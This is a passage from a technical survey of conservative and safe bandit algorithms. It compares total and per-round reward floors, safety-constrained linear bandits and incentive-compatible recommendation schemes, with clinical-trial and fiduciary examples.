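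Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps the set of weights that are plausible given the data. It finds the option that would be best under the most favourable weights in the set. It plays that option only if the total would stay above the floor under the least favourable weights, and otherwise follows the default policy. The penalty depends on d instead of the number of options, which helps when there are thousands of options but only a few features.

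Kazerouni and colleagues' penalty, unlike Conservative UCB's, does not grow with T as long as δ stays fixed, and they present this as an advantage. With the usual choice of δ = 1/T, the penalty does grow, logarithmically, as Du, Wang and Huang (2021) point out in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*.

In simulations with 100 arms, four features and 40,000 rounds, CLUCB never fell below the floor. Ordinary linear UCB was below it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the slack was small. CLUCB's regret per round stayed at the default policy's level for a while, then approached that of ordinary linear UCB.

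Garcelon and colleagues' changes work here too. They tested the changes on ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people, where the learner had to discover a new user's taste while keeping its total within 1% of a default joke's. Their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

### A floor on the rewards actually received

Rewards can fall below a floor through bad luck even when the true means satisfy it, but a company with debts has to repay them from the money it actually earned. Du and colleagues therefore apply the floor to the rewards received, and they guarantee it with certainty instead of with high probability.

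Their algorithm, GenCB, checks the floor without margins. It adds up the rewards so far and counts the next one as 0. If the total would still be above the floor, an ordinary algorithm such as UCB chooses the arm. Otherwise, GenCB uses the default.

In the example, GenCB also starts with nine default rounds and a trial in round 10. If the trial yields 1, GenCB has a total of 5.5 against a floor of 4.5, so it can run two more trials even if both yield 0. After the same success, Conservative UCB would need nine more default rounds before its next trial, because a single success does not raise the lower end of the arm's confidence interval above 0. If the first trial yields 0, GenCB also needs nine more default rounds.

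GenCB's expected penalty does not grow with T. It is proportional to H, the sum of 1/Δ(i) over the worse arms, so it can be very large if some arm is almost as good as the best. Conservative UCB's penalty does not have this problem. In simulations with 24 to 144 arms, GenCB's regret was well below Conservative UCB's and exceeded UCB's by an amount that stayed constant as T grew.

The guarantee is certain only if no reward can be below 0 and the default's reward is a known constant, or at least lies within a known range above 0. A bank deposit meets the second condition, but an established medical treatment that cures some patients and not others does not. A companion paper, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), explains that if the floor depends on the rewards a random default would actually have produced, even a learner that always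 makes the best choice can fall below it by bad luck. Allowing for this would take extra slack of order √t after t rounds.

The table compares the penalties without logarithmic factors. The last column uses the example's values of αμ0 = 0.05 and Δ0 = 0.1.

| Algorithm | What the floor applies to | Penalty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB (Wu and colleagues) | Means of the chosen arms | K/(αμ0) | 20K |
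| General version (Yang and colleagues) | Means of the chosen arms | KΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) | 13K |
| CLUCB (Kazerouni and colleagues) | Means, with d features | d²Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) | 13d² |
| Improved CLUCB (Garcelon and colleagues) | Means, with d features | d²Δ0/(αμ0)² | 40d² |
| GenCB (Du and colleagues) | Rewards received | HΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) | 13H |

These bounds are a poor guide to which algorithm to use. The improved version of CLUCB has a larger proved penalty than the original but had lower regret in the experiments.

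### When people only say which option they prefer

Most of this work builds on UCB, but there is also a conservative form of Thompson sampling for linear rewards. According to *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026), it keeps the same kind of budget. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the total reward so far and explores only while that bound is above the floor.

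Deb and colleagues study a problem where such a budget fails. The learner shows each person two options and observes only which one the person prefers. Search engines, recommender systems and companies that train language models on human preferences all collect this kind of feedback.

Comparisons reveal differences in quality but not its overall level. If every option became better by the same amount, people's preferences would stay the same. A lower bound on total quality can therefore stay loose however much data the learner collects. Deb and colleagues show that a learner using CLUCB's test unchanged can have linear regret, even if it knows exactly how good the default is. The constraint, which would otherwise only add a term to the regret, makes the regret linear because the learner cannot verify that it has a surplus.

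They solve this by defining the floor in terms of comparisons. An option's score is its probability of being preferred to the best available option, so the best option has a score of 1/2. Only the better of the two displayed options counts in each round, and the sum of these scores must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the default's total.

This definition also lets the learner keep learning while it rebuilds its budget. When an ordinary conservative learner runs out of budget, it uses the default, and it learns nothing from showing the default next to itself. Under the new floor, any pair that includes the default is safe, so the learner can show the default next to whichever promising option it would learn the most from.

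For linear quality, the resulting algorithm has regret of order d√T plus a penalty that does not grow with T, up to logarithmic factors. The penalty is proportional to d²/α², so halving the slack α quadruples it. In simulations, the algorithm stayed above the floor in every round, while its unconstrained counterpart fell below the floor early in nearly all settings.

Counting only the better option makes sense when people see both and can ignore the worse one, as with search results. It would do little to protect a patient who had to try two treatments to say which was better.

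## A guarantee in every round when rewards are noisy

The total floor applies to a sum, so one person can still do very badly under it. In the running example, with a default mean of 0.5 and 10% slack, the tenth patient may get an arm that never works, and the surplus built up by the first nine does nothing to help that patient.

The per-round floor forbids this, because it requires an expected reward of at least (1 − α)μ0 in every round, which is 0.45 in the example, however well earlier rounds went. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, argue for such a floor in clinical trials because it is unethical to prescribe a treatment that may make a patient's health worse. They suggest that the guarantee could help bring bandit algorithms into real trials. A 2015 review by Villar, Bowden and Wason had found no real trials that used them.

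A learner that meets the floor in every round also meets it in total, but a learner can meet it in total and still miss it in some rounds. Khezeli and Bitar tested CLUCB, Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm for meeting the total floor, on a problem where the default action had a mean reward of 2.24, the best action had a mean reward of 2.4 and the slack was 20%. CLUCB fell below the per-round floor early on.

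The personal floor, like the total floor, applies to the arms' true means. A learner under the personal floor needs only one permitted trial of each arm when rewards are static but hundreds when they are noisy, and every trial has to meet the floor.

### Why nothing certifies the first trial

Suppose results from one arm give no information about another. The learner has no prior and must choose a single arm in each round. It knows the default's mean and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

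Under these conditions the learner can never try a new arm. The arm might succeed 60% of the time or might always fail, and until the first trial the learner's records are the same in both cases. If it would try the arm in the first case, it would also try it in the second, where that round's expected reward is 0. Waiting doesn't help, because the learner gets no information about the new arm from playing the default for a thousand rounds, and the surplus from those rounds can't make up for a shortfall in a later one.

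Allowing 10% slack does not help either, because the learner may then use an arm with a mean as low as 0.45 but has no evidence that the new arm is that good. Letting the guarantee fail with a small probability δ helps little, since the learner can then try the new arm without evidence in only a fraction δ of runs. In the other runs it stays with the default and loses the default's gap, Δ0, in every round, so regret is linear.

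Outside data could end the deadlock, but the better arm in the running example would need about 800 results to qualify, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the people who supplied them. Khezeli and Bitar likewise note that no learner can guarantee safety without further assumptions. They assume a default with a known minimum reward and a threshold strictly below it. These assumptions are enough if the learner can either randomise or change the default by small amounts.

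### A lottery that uses the slack

If the floor applies to the expected reward before the arm is drawn, the learner can start exploring at once by playing the new arm with probability α and the default otherwise. Even if the new arm always yields zero reward, the expected reward is (1 − α)μ0, which equals the floor.

As results come in, the odds can improve. Let λ be the lower end of the new arm's confidence interval, with a minimum of 0. A lottery that gives the new arm with probability q has an expected reward of at least (1 − q)μ0 + qλ, so it meets the floor as long as

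q ≤ αμ0/(μ0 − λ)

Once λ reaches (1 − α)μ0, the limit is 1 and the learner no longer needs the lottery.

| Lower end of the new arm's range | Highest permitted probability | Average rounds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 1 |

Bahar and colleagues use the same formula for static rewards, where a known good arm offsets a risky one. Here the default offsets the new arm, and the surplus is the slack, αμ0, which is available in every round.

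#### What the waiting costs

The lottery delays the switch to a better arm. The following estimate of the resulting loss is an illustrative calculation, not a published theorem. It assumes that all the confidence margins hold and that there is one new arm, with mean μ0 + g, so the learner loses g each time it uses the default and nothing when it uses the new arm. As before, L is the logarithmic factor in the margins.

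1. After n trials, the new arm's average is at most √(L/n) below its true mean, and λ is another √(L/n) below the average. So λ is at least μ0 + g − 2√(L/n).
2. If each round has a probability q of producing a trial, the next trial takes 1/q rounds on average, and 1/q − 1 of them use the default. With the highest permitted q, this number is ((1 − α)μ0 − λ)/(αμ0).
3. By step 1, that is at most (2√(L/n) − g − αμ0)/(αμ0). It reaches zero by the time n is 4L/(g + αμ0)², and the learner then uses the new arm in every round.
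4. Adding up the numerators over all n from 1 to that point gives at most 4L/(g + αμ0). The expected number of default rounds is therefore at most 4L/(αμ0(g + αμ0)).
5. Each of these rounds loses g, so the extra regret is at most 4Lg/(αμ0(g + αμ0)), which is less than 4L/(αμ0). The wait for the very first trial adds at most g/α.

The guarantee adds a term to the regret that grows with T only through L. If the same steps are applied to each of K new arms and UCB chooses which to try, the total added regret is of order KL/(αμ0), the same order as Conservative UCB adds under the total floor. The lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved for the total floor also applies here, since the lottery meets that floor in expectation. So no other lottery could improve the order by more than a logarithmic factor.

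So protecting every round adds regret of about the same order as protecting the total, provided that the protection applies before the draw, but the constants differ. Suppose that the new arm succeeds 60% of the time, its running average equals its true mean, and L is 18, as it was for 10,000 rounds. The lottery then uses the default about 1,800 times and loses about 180 recoveries, while Conservative UCB would use it about 600 times and lose about 60. Under the total floor, each new success raises the estimated value of all past trials, which frees up budget. Under the per-round floor, later evidence that the arm is good cannot undo the rounds already spent waiting for earlier trials.

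The bound in step 5 is much higher, at 960 lost recoveries. Never exploring would lose 1,000, so the guarantee is almost worthless at this horizon, even though the likely loss is much smaller.

Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for lotteries is weaker when applied to a floor on reward, since it multiplies √(KT) by 10 in the example. But their theorem also covers costs unrelated to the reward, and in such problems the best permitted policy may itself be a lottery.

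#### What the lottery does not guarantee

One patient in ten gets the new arm in the early rounds, and that patient's expected reward could be 0. The objection to lotteries under the personal floor is stronger here, because the learner has no estimate of how good the untried arm is and relies on the worst case being rare enough. Under the personal floor, it at least had a prior for how good that arm was on average.

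Khezeli and Bitar's definition of safety would not allow this lottery. They require that the chosen action's own mean reach the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability includes the learner's random draws. A 10% chance of choosing an arm that always fails meets this definition only if δ is at least 10%. With a small δ, the learner must make every action safe, including the ones it uses to explore.

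### Small steps from a safe action

A guarantee in every round is possible when actions can be adjusted by small amounts. In the linear model with unknown weights, the d numbers can describe the action itself, such as the doses of d drugs. Actions can then be blended, and two similar actions have similar rewards. A doctor who knows one safe combination can therefore change it slightly without much risk.

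Khezeli and Bitar's method mixes a safe action with a random one. In the version in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, the learner plays

(1 − ρ) · default + ρ · ζ

where ζ is a random direction of length 1 and ρ is the size of the step. If the list of weights has length at most S, then the reward of ζ is at least −S. The mixture's expected reward is at least (1 − ρ)μ0 − ρS, which meets the floor as long as

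ρ ≤ αμ0/(μ0 + S)

This is the lottery formula with −S as the lowest possible reward. For μ0 = 0.5, S = 1 and 10% slack, ρ is 1/30. Every patient gets about 97% of the standard combination plus a small random change. The direction of this change varies from round to round, so the learner gradually gets information about all d weights.

The method protects each person much better than a lottery does, but it learns slowly. In a linear model, giving everyone the mixture has the same expected reward as a lottery that gives one person in 30 the whole of ζ and the rest the default. The mixture makes the effect 30 times smaller but leaves the noise unchanged, so the learner needs 30², or 900, mixed rounds to learn as much as it would from one full trial of ζ. The lottery would produce a full trial every 30 rounds on average.

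The method also depends heavily on the linear model. Small changes near a safe dose are fairly harmless even if the true response is curved, but the learner uses their results to decide that much larger changes are safe too. If a drug helps at low doses and harms at high ones, a straight line fitted to the low doses will wrongly predict that high doses help. Khezeli and Bitar cite earlier algorithms by Sui and others that handle smooth, curved responses, but these had no bounds on regret. Some choices, such as whether to perform a new operation, also cannot be blended, so only the lottery can be used for them.

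### How many cautious rounds the learner needs

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, called SEGE, chooses between exploring safely and using what it knows:

1. It estimates the weights from all past results and finds the action that looks best.
2. It plays that action if the lower end of its plausible reward is above the floor and the learner has enough information in every direction. The required amount grows in proportion to √t.
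3. Otherwise it plays a mixture. At first it mixes random steps into the default, but once some other action is provably at least as good as the default's guaranteed reward, it uses the one with the highest lower bound.

Its expected regret is of order √T log T. Even without a floor, no algorithm can do better than order √T on linear bandits, so the constraint changes the rate by at most a logarithmic factor. But the proof allows for order √T cautious rounds, each with a loss that does not shrink over time. The extra regret could therefore be a fixed share of the total however long the learner runs.

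In the simulation described above, SEGE stayed above the floor throughout all 250 runs. Its regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, but the growth slowed as SEGE needed fewer mixtures.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* reduces the number of cautious rounds to order log T by using a better rule for when to stop them. The best action's reward is above the floor by Δ0 + αμ0, because it beats the default by Δ0 and the floor is αμ0 below the default. Once the learner's uncertainty about every action is smaller than this gap, the best action is certain to pass the safety test in every later round. The information needed to reach that point grows only logarithmically with T, and each mixture adds a roughly fixed amount on average.

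The paper applies the rule to Thompson sampling and UCB. After the cautious rounds, both algorithms choose as usual, but only among actions that are safe for all plausible weights. Regret is of order √T · log^(3/2) T for Thompson sampling and √T · log T for UCB. These rates match the standard bounds for the algorithms without a floor, so the floor only adds a separate term to the regret, which becomes negligible for large enough T.

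If the learner does not know the default's reward, it can use the highest plausible value instead, but it still needs to know a lower bound on that reward. According to the paper, the bound on the number of cautious rounds then increases by a factor of (2 − α)², which is less than 4.

"Large enough" can mean very large. With two features, actions and weights of length at most 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and the running example's means and slack, the first term of the bound on cautious rounds is more than six million for T = 10,000 and 99% confidence. The algorithm's own stopping rule requires that much information, so the size of the bound is not just due to a loose proof. Run exactly as written, the algorithm would still be playing mixtures in round 10,000, and its regret would have grown linearly throughout.

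In the paper's simulations, with 20% slack and noise of standard deviation 0.1, both versions had lower regret than SEGE, and their regret varied much less between problems. In one run with a default of 0.5 and a floor of 0.4, the early mixtures had an expected reward of about 0.475, well above the floor, because the worst direction determines ρ and most random directions are less harmful.

### When the best action lies on the limit

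A limit on a quantity other than reward can rule out the best action, which a floor on reward can never do. Suppose a drug's benefit and side effects both increase with the dose, and no patient may have an expected side effect above some level. The best permitted dose is then the one whose expected side effect is exactly at that level.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies limits of this kind. The learner observes only each action's loss and must infer from it whether the action was within the limit. The algorithm first plays random actions from a small region known to be safe, then switches to a UCB rule restricted to actions that are safe for all plausible weights.

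The result depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between the limit and the best permitted action. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, order log T rounds of random exploration are enough to certify the best action, and regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The amount of exploration required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the gap is zero, no amount of data can certify the best action, because with any remaining uncertainty an action on the limit might be unsafe, so the learner always has to stop slightly short of it.

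How short depends on how long it explored. After m rounds of random exploration, the uncertainty is of order 1/√m, and the learner loses about that much in each later round. The exploration itself loses an amount proportional to m. The total,

m + T/√m

is smallest when m is of order T^(2/3), and regret is then also of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 while √T is 1,000. The loss per round still goes to zero, but more slowly.

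The same bound applies when the gap is positive but unknown, since the learner has to allow for a very small gap. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating the gap during exploration and stopping early if it turns out to be large. This worked well in their simulations, but they did not prove a better rate for it. They also left open whether another algorithm could improve on T^(2/3).

This is why slack matters so much under the per-round floor. With a floor on reward, the safety gap is Δ0 + αμ0. Δ0 is usually unknown, but α and μ0 are known, so the learner can rely on a gap of at least αμ0, which is positive. Without slack, it would lose this lower bound and have no room for its first small step.

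#### Better feedback restores the rate

The slower rate is partly due to how little information the learner gets. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019), the learner also measures the constrained quantity directly after each action, with some noise, as a doctor might record side effects as well as recoveries. Regret is then of order √T up to logarithmic factors, even if the best action lies exactly on the limit.

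The algorithm is Thompson sampling restricted to actions that are safe under all plausible values of the unknown parameters, with a wider spread of random guesses. It needs no separate exploration phase. The restriction makes the available actions look worse than the best one, so some guesses have to be more optimistic than usual to compensate. These guesses keep the learner testing actions near the edge of what it knows to be safe.

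The proof shows how much wider the spread must be. The learner may not be able to play the best action x*, but it can play a scaled-down version of it, because scaling an action down also scales down its side effects. The necessary reduction is proportional to the learner's uncertainty about x*. The spread of the random guesses is proportional to the same uncertainty, so a fixed factor is enough in every round. That factor is

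1 + 2M/C

where C is the limit and M is the largest possible size of a reward. With M = 1 and C = 0.5, it is 5.

The constraint therefore multiplies the main part of the regret bound by this factor. The bound never returns to the unconstrained level, although its rate in T is the same. The actual increase in regret may be smaller. Moradipari and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary Thompson sampling that knew the safe actions from the start, and the two had regret of the same order over 10,000 rounds. Reducing the extra spread over time lowered regret further, but they have no proof for that version.

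The extra randomness helps the learner expand its set of safe actions. In simulations, a UCB algorithm that simply ignored unsafe actions generally did badly, because its selection rule did not favor testing the actions that would have enlarged that set.

### Many related problems at once

A fiduciary often faces many similar problems, such as the same choice of treatments at different hospitals. If it has to gather evidence for each problem separately, in small steps, it needs many cautious rounds in total. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) pool results across problems, assuming that the problems' weights are all combinations of the same r patterns, where r is much smaller than the number of features d.

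Their algorithm plays mixtures of the default and a random step for the first √T rounds of each problem, which is 100 rounds when T is 10,000. It estimates the shared patterns from the results of all the problems together. It then plays the action that looks best for each problem and updates its estimates a few more times at increasing intervals. In experiments on synthetic data and film ratings, the algorithm met the floor and had lower regret than the alternatives they tested.

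They give a regret bound of order √(rJT) for J problems, compared with Jd√T for solving each one separately. The gain is smaller than this suggests, because the bound also contains a measure of how strong the shared patterns are, which they treat as a constant. They assume that every problem's weights have some minimum size, which forces this measure to grow at least as fast as √(J/r). The full bound is therefore at least of order J√T. This still removes the factor d, but the bound grows at least in proportion to the number of problems.

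The dependence on T is also less well supported than in the results for a single problem. The proof assumes that the features of the chosen actions are normally distributed with mean zero, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner chooses the actions. The proof then treats later losses as random errors that largely cancel out over time. But no action is better than the best one, so losses are never negative and cannot cancel out.

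## Consent in place of a guarantee: recommendations people choose to follow

The floors discussed so far limit what a learner may do, given the information it has. Another view is that exploration is acceptable if people willingly go along with it. If a person who knows only the prior, the algorithm and the recommendation does best by following the recommendation, the learner has not forced them to explore.

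Formally, for every round and every pair of arms i and j, an incentive-compatible algorithm must satisfy

E[μ(i) − μ(j) | the learner recommends arm i] ≥ 0

where each person assumes that everyone before them followed their recommendations. The average runs over everything the person doesn't know, including all the results so far. The personal floor is stricter in this respect, because it has to hold for each possible record of results separately.

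In the basic model, the learner loses nothing by sending only recommendations. A longer message would lead the person to some choice, and the learner could have recommended that choice instead.

### What a recommendation can conceal

Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this idea for two arms with static rewards. Chakarov and colleagues illustrate it with the pair of arms mentioned earlier. The first arm's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the second arm's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Left to themselves, people would take the first arm, which has the higher mean. If its reward turned out to be above 0.4, nobody who knew this would try the second.

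A learner that keeps its results private can explore both arms within three people:

1. The first person gets the first arm.
2. If that arm paid less than 0.4, the second person gets the second arm. If it paid more, the learner still recommends the second arm with probability 4/9.
3. If the second arm is still untried, the third person gets it. Otherwise the third person gets the better arm, as does everyone afterwards.

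The second person might hear "take the second arm" for two reasons. With probability 0.4, the first arm paid less than 0.4, and the second is better by 0.2 on average. With probability 0.6 × 4/9, or about 0.27, the learner is exploring, and the second arm is worse by 0.3 on average. The expected gain and loss are both 0.08, so the person has no reason to refuse. (Someone who is exactly indifferent might refuse anyway, so a careful learner would explore slightly less often.) If the second arm paid 1 only 10% of the time, the learner could explore with a probability of at most 1/81.

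The third person has a better reason to comply, because the recommendation often means that the second arm has already paid 1.

Total regret is about 0.54, however many people follow. An unconstrained learner would have a regret of 0.3, because it would start with the second arm, and one trial of that arm settles which is better. Consent therefore adds 0.24 to total regret, whereas the personal floor in this example adds 0.072 every round, indefinitely.

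The second person bears most of the burden. Their expected reward is 0.5, the same as without the learner, whereas a greedy learner would have given them 0.58.

### Hidden exploration

When rewards are noisy, one trial is not enough, so the learner has to explore many times without revealing which recommendations are exploratory. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis devised a method for this called hidden exploration, which mixes a few exploratory recommendations in with many ordinary good ones.

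Suppose people believe that a known treatment works about 60% of the time, and are as confident as if they had seen 98 earlier results. They know nothing about a new treatment, so they expect it to work half the time. The learner first gives everyone the known treatment until it has a precise estimate of that treatment's success rate. It then divides people into blocks, picks one person at random from each block to try the new treatment, and gives the others whichever treatment looks better.

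Someone who is advised to take the new treatment may be the explorer, who loses 0.1 on average, or may be getting that advice because the known treatment turned out to work less than half the time. People think the second case is unlikely, so the average gain from it is only about 0.0004 per person. In a block of B people, the advice is worth following if (B − 1) × 0.0004 is at least 0.1, which takes about 250 people.

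According to Sellke and Slivkins, algorithms of this kind have regret of order √T, the best possible rate, multiplied by a factor that depends on the prior. This factor can be arbitrarily large even with two arms, and in some standard cases it grows exponentially with the number of arms.

### Thompson sampling with self-interested users

Sellke and Slivkins found that ordinary Thompson sampling does not need to hide its exploration in this way once it has enough data, assuming the arms' means are independent under the prior.

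Without data, Thompson sampling usually fails the test. Its first draw comes from the prior, which the person already knows, so the recommendation gives them no new information. A person who hears "take the new treatment" would still expect it to work 50% of the time and would choose the one that works 60% of the time. Later draws depend on results the person has not seen, so a recommendation becomes evidence that the arm is good.

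Their main theorem says that Thompson sampling is incentive compatible if it starts with at least

N = C · ln(1/δ) / ε²

results from every arm. Here δ is the smallest prior probability that any given arm is the best, ε is the smallest value of E[max(μ(i) − μ(j), 0)] over all pairs of arms, and C is a constant that they do not calculate. The proof compares the learner with one that knows the true means:

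1. A learner that knew the means would recommend arm i only when it was the best. In those cases, arm i beats any other arm j by at least ε on average.
2. With N results per arm, the learner's estimates in those cases are off by an average of order √(ln(1/δ)/N).
3. Once N is large enough, this error is smaller than ε, so the person still gains by following the recommendation.

If all the arms have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling needs no initial data to be incentive compatible. To show this, Sellke and Slivkins multiply arm i's expected lead over arm j by the probability that arm i is the best, both given the data so far. Thompson sampling is incentive compatible in a round if this product is at least 0 on average. With equal prior means, it starts at 0. A success for arm i raises both factors and a failure lowers both, while results from arm j have the opposite effect. Because the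 factors rise or fall together in each case, the average of their product cannot fall. Results from other arms leave the lead unchanged.

The learner must switch to Thompson sampling at a round fixed in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal something about the results, and people might stop following its advice.

After the switch, regret is of the usual order √(KT). Requiring consent therefore adds at most the number of rounds needed to collect the initial results. The learner might also get these results from elsewhere. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that restaurants joining a platform could pay for their own first trials. The number of trials needed per arm grows only with log K when beliefs about each arm are weak enough, so the fee would stay modest on a large platform.

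### Collecting the first results

If nobody supplies the data, the learner has to persuade people to produce it. Sellke and Slivkins speed this up by using past exploration to make further exploration easier to justify. In the treatment example, good advice to take the new treatment was worth only 0.0004 per person while the learner had no results on it. A learner with plenty of results on both treatments could recommend the new one whenever it was better, which is worth about 0.08 per person, or 200 times as much.

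Their algorithm takes the arms in order of prior mean and works in phases of N rounds:

1. It waits for the rare case where the first few results of every earlier arm are all failures. The next arm then looks best, and recommending it in that case makes up for a tiny probability p of exploring it in other cases.
2. In each later phase, if the learner has already explored the arm, it uses the results to recommend the arm selectively. The benefit to people in those cases allows it to raise p by a factor of 1 + λ.
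3. It repeats this until p reaches 1, when it is certain to have N results from the arm.

Because p grows exponentially, a tiny starting value does little harm. In the treatment example, the known treatment would have to fail 21 times in a row before the new one looked better, and the probability of that is about one in 18 million. The algorithm starts p at about one in two billion, and p still reaches 1 after roughly 2,700 phases.

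Simple hidden exploration would be faster here, since it needs only about 250 rounds per result. Sellke and Slivkins accept that it may be enough for "well-behaved" priors. The advantage of their method is a guarantee that stays reasonable for much harder priors. The total number of rounds is of order

(K·N/G) · ln(1/(G·p₀))

where p₀ is the probability of the initial run of failures and G is the smallest expected advantage, E[max(μ(j) − μ(q), 0)], of an arm j over any lottery q among the arms that look better beforehand.

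### Why strong beliefs are expensive

Some of this delay is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm is certain to try arm 2 within T rounds, and let n be the number of times it does so. People follow the recommendation only if arm 2 is at least as good as arm 1 on average, so adding up over all rounds gives E[n·(μ(2) − μ(1))] ≥ 0. The learner does best by this measure if it uses arm 2 in all T rounds when it is better and just once when it is worse. Even then,

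T ≥ E[max(μ(1) − μ(2), 0)] / E[max(μ(2) − μ(1), 0)]

With more arms, the same bound holds for any arm compared with any lottery over the arms.

Each person who gets arm 2 as an experiment has to be balanced by people who get it because it is better. If everyone is nearly sure that arm 2 is worse, this takes a great many people. The table applies the formula to two treatments that people knew nothing about until they saw a few results, which were all successes for the first treatment and all failures for the second.

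| Earlier results for each treatment | Minimum rounds to be sure of trying the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 71 |
| 5 | 8,581 |
| 10 | 13.5 million |

Each further pair of results multiplies the minimum by more than four. Sellke and Slivkins prove that this exponential growth is general. If two arms' prior means differ by a fixed amount and people's beliefs about each arm are as firm as M results would make them, any method needs a number of rounds at least exponential in M. The upper bound for their own algorithm is also exponential in M.

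But the number of rounds can greatly overstate the loss. If everyone in the table's example got the first treatment during the minimum wait, the total regret, averaged over the prior, would be less than 1, because the second treatment is rarely better. Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether an algorithm could collect the data with much lower average regret than their bound allows. Even if average regret is low, millions of people might miss out on the second treatment in the rare case where it is better.

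A fiduciary's situation is often easier than the table suggests, because people know the default well and have only vague ideas about the alternatives. Sellke and Slivkins show that firm beliefs about a single arm increase the number of rounds only polynomially. In the treatment example, the lower bound is just over two rounds. Under the personal floor, a predictable default was the hardest case, because the default could not turn out worse than expected and so lower the floor. Under consent, exploration needs only doubt about the new arm. If people hold firm beliefs about two arms, the number of rounds grows exponentially again.

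The number of arms, K, usually matters less. The number of rounds needed to collect a fixed amount of data on each arm grows only in proportion to K if every arm has some chance of exceeding the highest prior mean, but it can grow exponentially with K if some arm has no such chance. This is because a person could instead pick at random among many well-regarded arms, whose average quality is almost certain to be good, and a recommendation of the weaker arm has to outweigh that near-certainty.

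#### Options that resemble each other

These results assume that one arm's quality gives no information about another's. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) studies the linear model, where d numbers, such as doses, describe each action and the weights on those numbers are unknown. Earlier work by Sellke gave an example in which collecting the initial data takes a number of rounds exponential in d. In that example, the action that looks best is at a corner of the set of permitted actions. A little new information doesn't change which corner looks best, so the learner can't use it to steer people to a different action.

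Schiffer and Sellke show that the problem disappears if the actions form a ball. Any hint about the weights then slightly changes which action looks best, and people will accept the new one. The result of that action gives the learner a better hint, which allows a move at least twice as large in the unexplored direction. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in d. The learner can then switch to Thompson sampling, although existing theory for this setting shows only that people have almost no reason to disobey its recommendations.

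### Arms that nobody will try

No algorithm can persuade people to try an arm if another arm is certain to be at least as good as they expect it to be. If everyone knows that the default works at least half the time, and a new treatment has an expected success rate of 50%, no private result could make the new one look better. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, apart from some degenerate priors, an incentive-compatible algorithm can explore arm i exactly when

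Pr(μ(j) < E[μ(i)]) > 0 for every other arm j

As under the personal floor, regret is linear if the excluded arm might be the best. But consent excludes fewer arms, because it rules one out only if the default could never have turned out badly, whereas the personal floor can block an arm whenever the default turns out to be good. The two exclude the same arms in the earlier worst case, where the default's reward is always 1 and the other arms' means are just below 1.

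### The objection that consent depends on ignorance

In the first example, suppose the first arm yields a reward of 0.9. The learner may still recommend an arm with an average reward of 0.4 to the second person, who agrees only because they don't know about the 0.9. Bahar and colleagues write that people could naturally see such advice as "a betrayal of trust", since some of them would have done better by ignoring the system and taking the default.

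A defender can reply that nobody has been deceived. The person knew the odds of being an explorer before agreeing, and given those odds, following the advice was at least as good as any alternative. They also benefit from what earlier people explored. From the fourth person onwards, everyone in the example expects 0.7, compared with 0.5 without the learner. Patients accept a similar bargain when they join a randomised trial knowing that they may get the worse treatment.

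The comparison with clinical trials is weaker than it looks, because doctors are supposed to share what they already know about the treatments with patients. The learner has to withhold its record, since the second person would refuse the recommendation if they saw it. Clients usually go to a fiduciary because the fiduciary knows more, and the duty of loyalty would mean little if it didn't cover that knowledge. The reply is stronger for a platform that only offers suggestions than for a doctor or a trustee.

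### Meeting both standards

An algorithm can satisfy the personal floor and still give advice that people would refuse. In the three-arm example, with prior means of 15, 10 and 5, a lottery may send the second person to the third arm. That person knows only one arm has been tried, so the second arm is still worth 10 on average, and they will take it instead.

Bahar and colleagues therefore combine FEE, their algorithm for the personal floor, with hidden exploration:

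1. The first person gets the default.
2. If the default paid less than every other arm's prior mean, the next K − 1 people get whichever arm looks best. Otherwise they get the default.
3. The learner divides everyone else into phases of B people. One person in each phase, chosen at random, gets FEE's next recommendation. The others get the arm that looks best if the learner has found one that beats the default, and otherwise they get the default.
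4. Once FEE has finished exploring, everyone gets the best arm it has found.

The phase length depends on how often each arm looks clearly best. Let ξ and γ be positive numbers such that, for every arm, the probability that its prior mean exceeds the rewards of all the other arms by more than ξ is above γ. Good advice to take that arm is then worth at least about ξγ per person. An explorer loses at most H, the top reward. The good advice to the other B − 1 people makes up for this if (B − 1)ξγ is at least H, so Bahar and colleagues set

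B = ⌈H/(ξγ)⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the three-arm example, the third arm determines the length. Its prior mean of 5 exceeds both other rewards by at least 2 only when neither is above 3, which has a probability of about 2.5%. With ξ just below 2, this gives phases of 612 people. FEE on its own could explore with the second person, but the combined algorithm explores with only one person in 612.

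Compared with the best learner under the personal floor, the loss is O(KH³/(Tξγ)) per round, or O(KH³/(ξγ)) in total. This is FEE's bound multiplied by roughly the length of a phase, and the total does not grow with T. Adding consent to the floor therefore adds a constant loss, though possibly a large one. These bounds exclude the permanent loss from the floor itself, because the benchmark learner incurs it too.

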